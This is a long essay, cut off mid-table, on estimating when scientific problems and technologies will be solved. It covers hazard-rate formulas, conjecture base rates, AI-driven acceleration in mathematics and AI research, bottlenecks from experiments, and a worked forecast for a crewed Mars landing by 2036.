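The simplest estimate uses only the time a problem has been open. Suppose the problem has a constant *hazard rate*, λ, meaning that its chance of being solved in any year stays the same for as long as it remains unsolved. The chance that it survives T years is then e^(−λT). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible before any evidence comes in. T years of failure make high rates less plausible, and the forecaster allows for this by weighting each rate by e^(−λT). Averaged over those weights, the chance of surviving another t years is T/(T + t), which leaves:

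chance of a solution in the next t years = t/(T + t)

One way to estimate the chance that an open problem will be solved in the next ten years is to divide 10 by the sum of 10 and the number of years it has been open. A problem that has been open for 50 years gets 10/60, or 17%. If it is still open 50 years later, it gets 10/110, or 9%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula from Laplace's older rule of succession, which gives a chance of (S + 1)/(N + 2) that the next trial will succeed after S successes in N trials. But it is unclear what counts as a trial when someone is waiting for an event. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer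 approaches 50%, which is what t/(T + t) gives.

### The prior and the clock

The flat prior is far too optimistic about new problems, giving a problem posed last year a 91% chance of being solved within ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* finds the same fault in the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first trial. It recommends choosing a lower figure based on past cases or common sense.

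In the waiting-time formula, a forecaster can do this by adding imaginary years of failure. Someone who would have expected a rate of around 1% a year before any work began can add 100 years to T, which lowers the estimate from 17% to 10/160, or 6%. The forecaster can also use a prior that favours low rates, which means raising T/(T + t) to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the estimate for the 50-year-old problem is 9%.

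The estimate also depends on the starting date. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) discusses the "P versus NP" problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The problem dates either from a 1956 letter by Kurt Gödel or from Stephen Cook's precise statement of it in 1971. In 1981, those dates would have given a 29% or 50% chance of a solution within ten years. In 2026, they give 12.5% or 15%, so the choice of date matters most for young problems.

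Technologies often have several plausible starting dates. In 1944, a forecaster estimating when someone would make a useful solar cell could have counted from Becquerel's discovery of the photovoltaic effect in 1839, which gives a 9% chance within ten years, or from Fritts's selenium cells in 1883, which gives 14%. Bell Labs made a useful cell in 1954.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of attempts if more people join the search every year. The same formula works with T and t measured in research effort instead. Suppose effort starts at one unit a year and grows by 5% annually. Researchers put in 209 units over the first 50 years and 144 over the next ten. The chance of a solution in those ten years is 144/353, or about 41%, whereas the formula gives 17% if T and t are measured in years.

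If research effort grows steadily, a problem's age soon stops affecting the estimate. A century-old problem also has a 39% chance, and no problem has less, because the latest decade always contains at least 39% of all the effort so far. This seems far too high for a famous problem that several generations have failed to solve. The calculation also assumes that work on this one problem grows as fast as research in general, but researchers lose interest in many hard problems.

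The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a more cautious version. It assumes that a problem needs a fixed but unknown amount of effort, and that every doubling of the total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves it. If z is the effort so far, z′ is the effort by the end of the forecast and y is the most the problem could plausibly need, the chance of success is ln(z′/z)/ln(y/z). In the example above, this gives 23% if the problem might need up to ten times the effort so far, and 11% if it might need up to a hundred times.

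### How long conjectures stayed open

Mathematical conjectures are a convenient test because their dates are fairly clear and a proof or disproof usually settles them. In a 2010 *New Scientist* article, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the histories of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Critics objected that leaving out unsolved problems makes the typical wait look too short.

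Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. In the simplest model that fitted, an open conjecture had a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, which means an average wait of 100 years. Three other distributions fitted about as well, so the data can't show that the rate is constant. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data, and that the number of mathematicians had changed too much, for a meaningful result.

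They nevertheless put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. At 1% a year, a problem still open in January 2012 had only about a 12% chance of being settled by the end of 2024. The 41% matches the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be settled within 53 years, a calculation that ignores the 41 years it had already been open. They say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so the match may be a coincidence. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

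The research group AI Impacts began a similar study in 2014 and updated its list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after they were posed. This means that open conjectures were resolved at a rate of about 0.6% a year. The method counts each unsolved conjecture as having stayed open until the present, so it avoids the main fault of the *New Scientist* estimate.

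The table shows the chance of a solution in the next ten years under each model.

| Time open so far | Counting years, flat prior | Counting effort, 5% growth | Constant 1% a year | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 62% | 10% | 6% |
| 50 years | 17% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 years | 9% | 39% | 10% | 6% |

This evidence suggests that counting years with a flat prior gives acceptable forecasts for problems about a century old, but much too optimistic ones for younger problems. Forecasts based on counting effort seem too optimistic for problems of any age.

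Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember, which could bias the typical wait in either direction. Conjectures solved within a few years may never become famous, so the lists would overstate the wait. But people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the wait look too short. The figures are better suited to forecasting famous open problems than ordinary research questions.

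Lipton and Regan point out that a constant rate conflicts with the idea that the longer a problem has been open, the longer it will probably stay open. For a problem that has been open for a century, t/(T + t) gives a 33% chance of a solution in the next 50 years. A constant rate of 2% a year, which fits the data better once short-lived conjectures are left out, gives 64%.

The two can be reconciled if the surviving problems get harder but more mathematicians work on them. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* infers from the steady yearly rate of proofs that each doubling of effort brings roughly the same return. This suggests a correction to the effort formula. If effort in mathematics grew by about 2% a year, as Hisano and Sornette assume from world population, the flat prior implies that about 2% of old problems should fall each year. The observed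 rates are about a half and a third of that. Raising the formula's chance of failure to the power 0.5 or 0.3 matches these rates and lowers the 41% to about 23% or 15%. Even these figures may be too high, because the number of mathematicians probably grew faster than the population.

In 2026 the rate rose abruptly. At 1% a year, slightly less than one conjecture on a list of 84 should be resolved annually. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof,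 forecasters expected it in 2035. A new method can raise the hazard rate of hundreds of problems at once, and an average over past centuries would not reveal that in advance.

Some forecasters had allowed for faster progress. By January 2025, 182 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had put a 58% chance on another Millennium Prize problem being solved before 2028. Six of these million-dollar problems were then open. If each had a 1% chance of being solved in any given year, the chance of at least one being solved within three years was about 17%.

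### Sudden jumps

A discovery can also show up as a leap in something people already measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such leaps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by two units a year, and the next record comes five years later and is 200 units higher, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

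AI Impacts found that 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one of more than a century. Ten events produced jumps of over a century that clearly broke from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The energy reached by particle accelerators showed no jump of even ten years.

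The average trend had about 0.001 clear jumps of a century's progress a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one in a decade. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The count also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, but none against one that steepens faster. Still, a forecaster extrapolating a trend towards a distant threshold should allow about a 1% chance that a discovery will reach it a century early.

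Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends in single features, such as the height of a building, but in only two of six trends in measures closer to a product's purpose. A builder can break a height record by spending enough money on one tower, but it is harder to make a product suddenly better at its main job.

### A planet forecast for May 2011

Forecasters can sometimes estimate when a discovery will come by extending a measured trend. In *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet*, Arbesman and Laughlin (2010) tried to predict when astronomers would find a planet with roughly Earth's mass and a temperature that might allow liquid water. Astronomers had been finding planets around other stars since 1995, and their methods were improving.

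Arbesman and Laughlin scored 370 known planets from 0 (uninhabitable) to 1 (Earth-like) on mass and temperature. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best score in each year and noted when it came close to 1. To allow for luck in which planets astronomers had found, they repeated this 10,000 times with random resamples of the 370. The median date for discovering an Earth-like habitable planet was early May 2011, and they considered an error of a month in either direction reasonable. The full spread of results was much wider, with a 66% chance of such a discovery by the end of 2013, according to Universe Today's *Scientists Predict Earth-Like Habitable Exoplanet Will Be Found in 2011*. The chance rose to 75% by 2020 but did not reach 95% until 2264.

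On 29 September 2010, Durrani (2010) reported in *Astronomers find 'potentially' habitable exoplanet* the announcement of a planet called Gliese 581g. This seemed to beat the forecast, which Arbesman and Laughlin had released only weeks earlier. But *Stellar Activity Masquerading as Planets in the Habitable Zone* (2014) concluded that 581g was a false detection caused by activity on the star, as was its neighbour 581d, which had the highest score of the 370 planets and so helped to shape the curve. In December 2011 astronomers confirmed Kepler-22b, which orbits in the habitable zone, but the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2011) judged it too big to count.

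The first good candidate came in April 2014, nearly three years after the median date. *An Earth-sized Planet in the Habitable Zone of a Cool Star* (2014) announced Kepler-186f, with a radius about 1.11 times Earth's. *The Impact of Stellar Distances on Habitable Zone Planets* (2018) raised the estimate to 1.31, closer to a "super-Earth" than a twin of Earth, and noted that nobody had reliably measured the planet's mass. The forecast specified a mass, so a strict judge would not count Kepler-186f.

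If it does count, the planet trend was right about the decade but badly overconfident about the month. The waiting-time formula, counting from 1995, would have given a probability of 18% by the end of 2013 and 41% by the end of 2020. Its average Brier score for those dates is 0.19, slightly better than the trend's 0.25. Two dates for one planet are too few to show which method is better, but the trend's extra detail did not obviously help. The Kepler telescope found 186f by the transit method, which looks for the dimming of a star as a planet crosses it. When Arbesman and Laughlin tried to use only planets found that way, their model could not produce a definite date.

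### Where the model breaks

The waiting-time formula assumes that a solution exists. A conjecture usually has a proof or a disproof, but a drug or material with the desired properties may be impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks a device is 80% likely to be possible and that, if it is, someone will build it at a rate of 1% a year. After 50 years without success, the chance that it is possible has fallen to 71%. The chance that someone will build it in the next ten years is then 6.7%, compared with 9.5% for a device that is certainly possible.

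Problems that need several steps take longer still. If one step has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of completing it within ten years is 39%. If a second step of the same difficulty can start only after the first, the chance of finishing both is 9%, and for three steps it is 1.4%. Multiplying 39% by 39% would give 15%, which is too high because the second step has only the years left after the first. The hazard rate for the whole problem also rises as researchers complete steps, whereas in the simple formula the chance falls with every year of failure. It is hard to know how much an early success should count because, as the Global Priorities Project notes, one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

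The formula can't be applied to an accidental discovery that nobody had listed. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, found X-rays unexpectedly in 1895 while experimenting with cathode rays. A forecaster can still estimate how often surprises of a certain size occur in a field. Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of no further event in the next t years at (T/(T + t))^(S + 1), where S is the number of events in a fixed past period of T years. If a field had three major surprises in the past 60 years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten is 46%. The forecaster can't tell from this what the surprise will be, so Popper's objection still holds for the content.

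People also choose which problems to ask about, and when. Lipton learned of P versus NP within months of Cook's statement. If he had learned of it at a random point in the time it stays unsolved, the chance of it remaining unsolved until 2019 would have been one in a thousand. But researchers tend to hear about new problems in their own field early. A forecaster who asks about a problem because it has just made the news may instead be asking shortly before it is solved.

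### When a discovery is ripe

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection, and colleagues presented their work together in 1858. When independent researchers make the same discovery at about the same time, the hazard rate had probably risen beforehand. A second team with only a 2% chance of success each year would rarely follow the first within a year. Shared ideas, data or instruments can make a discovery *ripe*, so that if one person misses it, someone else will probably find it soon.

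Near-simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember them and because the teams may not be independent. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes two solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released one in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. OpenAI's solution was already public by then, so the dates alone can't show that the teams worked independently.

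A forecaster also needs to recognise that a discovery is ripe before it is made. Signs include rival teams with partial results and a new instrument built for the purpose, such as the Kepler telescope. But experts can miss the signs, or there may be none. By mid-August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved", about three months before Alpöge announced the proof.

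## Whether discovery is slowing down or speeding up

Forecasters who base a hazard rate on past discoveries assume that research will continue at about the same pace. Economists have found that each advance takes far more researchers than it used to, which suggests a slower pace, but in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for generations, which suggests a faster one. Both can be true because the pace of discovery depends on how much research people and machines do and how much each unit of research yields.

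### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as a product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. The density of computer chips, for example, kept doubling on schedule after the early 1970s, but by the time Bloom and colleagues studied it, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. An earlier draft of their study put the fall in productivity at about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate productivity halves in roughly ten years, so chip companies have to double their research effort every decade to stay on trend. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity in every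 industry, product and group of firms they examined.

These figures don't show that progress in chips slowed. A forecaster in 1975 who extended the trend would have done well, because the industry kept adding researchers. Extending the trend becomes unsafe once companies stop adding researchers, since growth could then fall by as much as half over the following decade.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects to treating constant percentage growth as normal. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. The latest doubling therefore added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it isn't surprising that it took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it makes little difference to a forecaster, because the next doubling will still need more work than the last.

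### The dispute over disruptive papers

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analyzed citations and reported that papers and patents had become less "disruptive" over several decades, meaning that later researchers were less likely to cite a new work without also citing the older work behind it. Their index of disruptiveness runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only a new paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the new paper scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

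The index gives a misleading score when a database is missing a paper's reference list. In the example, the two papers that cite only the sources drop out of the count, and the other eight all seem to cite the new paper alone, so the score rises to 8/8, or 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the reported decline to such cases. Leaving out works with no recorded references removed the decline for papers and reduced it for patents. Park and colleagues had tested their result by shuffling citations at random, but the shuffle kept each work's number of references, so a paper wrongly recorded as having none would still have had none.

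Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) with a regression that adjusts for works without references. Papers without references scored 0.69 higher than other papers, and patents without references scored 0.54 higher than other patents. After the adjustment, papers from 1969 still scored about 0.013 lower than those from 1945. That difference is statistically clear but very small. A change of two percentage points in the share of papers without references would move the unadjusted average by about the same amount.

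Missing references probably don't explain the whole decline, but they make its size uncertain. The index also measures how researchers use earlier work, which has no obvious connection to how soon someone will solve a given problem. The figures on research productivity are more useful for estimating dates.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence that discovery is speeding up comes from mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On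 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced the stronger result that Williams describes, in which the blowup needs no outside force.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then steering the search towards one where two ideas might combine. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers.

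Nobody has yet produced a version of the proof that people can read. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why. Anyone who forecast a proof by the end of 2026 was right, unless they also expected mathematicians to be able to explain it.

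Dated forecasts for these particular problems are scarce. The closest is from January 2025, when Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved before 2028. If the 2026 proofs count, this happened more than a year before the deadline, and the forecast has a Brier score of 0.18. A constant 1% chance per year for each problem implies a forecast of 17%, which would have scored a worse 0.69. One event isn't enough to show that the forecasters were well calibrated, but they were right to expect more than the historical rate.

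Forecasters did much worse on individual events, such as AI's gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad, which came sooner than they expected. It seems to have been easier to predict that some famous problem would be solved than to predict which one.

### How long a task AI can finish

Software is the other field with good measurements of AI progress. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the figures for several models.

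| Model | Release | Length of task the model finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and a little faster than every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold a year, compared with about threefold under METR's old estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

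The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

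A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. If so, the rise from 4 to 40 minutes overstates the progress in 2023 and 2024, and progress has since accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

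However, these tests have clear answers, and everyday research is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. This gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from real tasks that were impossible to complete, an objection Naam discusses.

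METR's newest tests show weaker results for AI models on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration that seems to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

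### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR has also investigated whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

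METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

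Even forecasters who follow AI closely had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That whole range is below METR's interval for Anthropic, though its upper end is close to the 1.4 for all developers.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power for training keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed,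 research labour must increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The last step is the effect that Bloom and colleagues measured in chips. Anthropic's researchers may be getting ten times as much done while each improvement gets harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI adds labour faster than ideas get harder to find, and on when computing power runs short. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could plausibly slow progress later.

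### Years that AI cannot shorten

AI has sped up discovery most clearly in fields where a computer can check the answer. The proof checker Lean tests whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, but they don't have to wait for an experiment. Quick checking also helps developers train AI models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. It is hard to reward a model this way if nobody will know for years whether it succeeded.

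Research in most other sciences involves waiting. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei points out that a laboratory test on cells or chemicals may need days or weeks. Tests on animals can last for months or longer, and tests on people commonly run for years, with some long-term effects showing only after decades. Engineers also need time to build a large machine, however quickly they design it.

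A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project normally takes ten years, and nobody can shorten six of them because they consist of trials and construction. If AI makes the other four years of work go ten times faster, that work takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 6.4. The tenfold speed-up has cut the total by only about a third. Doing the same work a hundred times faster would save only about another four months. In general:

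new duration = fixed years + (remaining years ÷ speed-up)

| Fixed years in a ten-year project | Duration if the rest goes 10 times faster | Duration if the rest goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 0.1 years |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 9 | 9.1 years | 9.0 years |

A proof has almost no fixed years, while a treatment that needs a long clinical trial may have many. A project can finish within a ten-year forecast only if its fixed years fit within those ten. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, a 15-year project with six fixed years shrinks to 6.9 years, so it could finish in time. A 20-year project with twelve fixed years shrinks only to 12.8, and extra intelligence can't finish it in ten years unless someone also shortens the fixed part.

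The same limit applies to writing software. In a discussion by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's productivity estimates, one commenter considers a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If output depends strictly on both kinds of work, even instant coding can at most double the team's output.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that such limits exist but predicts that "powerful AI" will compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5–10 years after it arrives. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He expects it to do everything a biologist does, including directing experiments and inventing methods, and compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

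Amodei names four things that hold biology back: poor data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of living things, and human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials. His argument for a tenfold speed-up is that a few discoveries can overcome the complexity and make up for the poor data. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

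The CRISPR example relies on hindsight, which weakens it. Bacteria have many odd features, and in the 1980s nobody knew which would prove useful, so a more intelligent researcher might still have had to test many of them. The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology following from the major discoveries, as Amodei believes it mostly does. If half of all progress went ten times faster and the other half continued as before, ten years would bring 55 years of progress, which is still within the prediction, but five years would bring only about 27.

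Many biologists have long doubted that AI could do so much. Their usual objection, as Amodei summarises it, is that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve what exists. He replies that an AI able to run experiments would produce its own. That would address the lack of data but not the time research takes, so he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers must repeat many experiments before they learn what they need.

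The two sides disagree most about how much clinical trials can be shortened. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. A drug with a large effect could pass much faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks medicine could still progress rapidly if the process took about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because Covid-19 was spreading so fast that a trial could count infections within months. A trial of a drug against ageing might take decades unless researchers found a reliable early sign that it worked.

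Neither side has made precise forecasts for 2030. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, Amodei's compressed century would finish between 2031 and 2036. A full tenfold rate from the start of 2027 would bring 40 years of biological progress by the end of 2030, but Amodei expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, so his view implies less progress than that by 2030. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances Amodei imagines in the compressed century, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Those who expect bottlenecks to dominate seldom give dates, but their view implies that medicine in 2030 will be only a little more advanced than it would have been after four ordinary years, even if AI has transformed mathematics and software by then.

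The number of new treatments in 2030 may not show whether discovery is slowing down or speeding up. Suppose biologists start ten times as many projects as usual in January 2027, and each takes 6.4 years. All of them will finish in the middle of 2033, so few new cures by 2030 would be consistent with either view. Counting new research tools and techniques would be a better early test, because these don't need clinical trials. Amodei's estimates imply a rise from about one major discovery a year to ten, though someone would have to define "major" before the counting began.

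## How to put a probability on a claim ten years ahead

Defining the terms before the count begins is also the first step in putting a probability on a claim about the next ten years. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down the claim, with its date, stage, threshold and judge.
2. Find base rates in at least two reference classes.
3. Make a separate estimate from a measured trend or, if there isn't one, from the waiting time so far.
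4. List what still has to happen and multiply the probabilities.
5. Adjust for evidence that the earlier estimates left out.
6. Average over the main scenarios.
7. Check the answer against related forecasts.
8. List events in the next two years that should change the number.

Nobody has shown that the whole procedure works ten years ahead, but it combines methods that have some evidence behind them, and critics can see which number they disagree with. The worked example is the claim that a person will land on Mars by the end of 2036.

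### The claim and its base rates

A testable version might read: "At least one person reaches the surface of Mars alive by the end of 31 December 2036 (UTC), according to a public statement by NASA or the European Space Agency." The stage is a working demonstration and the threshold is one living person. A crew that only orbits the planet doesn't count, and the person doesn't have to return to Earth. This claim is much weaker than Altman's "beginning space colonization".

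A forecaster can get almost any base rate by choosing a convenient reference class. The National Academies describe a safeguard by Green and Armstrong. Several experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. An administrator then turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance.

For a crewed Mars mission, the closest reference class is earlier target dates. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun drew up a plan for 1985, according to National Geographic (2015). Day's *Forever Mars* adds his 1962 statement that an expedition would be possible in 15 or 20 years, and later articles and books that gave dates of 1988, 1995 and 1999. doc.surf's *list of crewed mars mission plans* includes three more target years up to now: 2017, 2021 and 2026. Nobody has gone, and a crew leaving now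 would not arrive this year. With no successes in eight target dates, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%, chance of being met.

The eight misses are weaker evidence than they look. Day regards dates in titles as marketing, meant to make a mission seem achievable, and most of the plans failed for the same reason, which was that no government chose to pay for them. Von Braun's dates also varied widely. In 1954, between making his two optimistic predictions, he wrote that people would not be ready until 2054 or later.

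A broader class is dated technology forecasts of all kinds. At a ten-year horizon, roughly a third to two-fifths of these came true within three years of the predicted date. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is developing the Starship rocket for Mars, said in summer 2026 that people would land there in "roughly 5 to 7 years", Benzinga reported. That means 2031 to 2033, so the deadline allows for a delay of three years or more. But a third is surely too high, because most forecasts in this class concerned something easier than landing people on Mars.

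There is no measured trend to extend towards a first landing, so we use the waiting-time formula, t/(T + t). Von Braun published a technical plan in 1953, 73 years ago, so the chance in the next ten years is 10/83, or 12%. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) dates Musk's unveiling of Starship to a decade ago. Counting from then would give 50%, but the formula's estimates are far too high for young projects.

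### Four launch windows

None of these estimates accounts for the planets' orbits. Ships use the least fuel to reach Mars if they leave during a window of about a month that opens every 26 months. Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) puts the latest window in November 2026. Counting forward, the next ones open around January 2029, March 2031, May 2033 and July 2035. A ship that leaves in July 2035 can arrive in 2036, but the next window, in September 2037, is too late.

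Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported on 7 December that Musk now hopes to land the first Starship on Mars in five to six years, without a crew for safety reasons. To meet that date, the ship would have to leave around March 2031, because one that left in May 2033 would not arrive until about the end of that year. If the landing succeeded, a crew could leave in May 2033 or July 2035. A delay of one launch window would leave only July 2035 for the crew, and after a delay of two, nobody could land in time unless SpaceX skipped the uncrewed test.

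Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time*), and it must refuel there before it can go on to Mars. Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but nobody has docked two ships and pumped hundreds of tonnes of supercold propellant from one to the other, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Werner (2026) reports in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* that no such refuelling had taken place by November. According to Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, each ship bound for Mars needs about 12 tanker launches.

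The table gives a rough probability for each remaining step. The figures are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

| Step, assuming that every step above it has succeeded | Probability |
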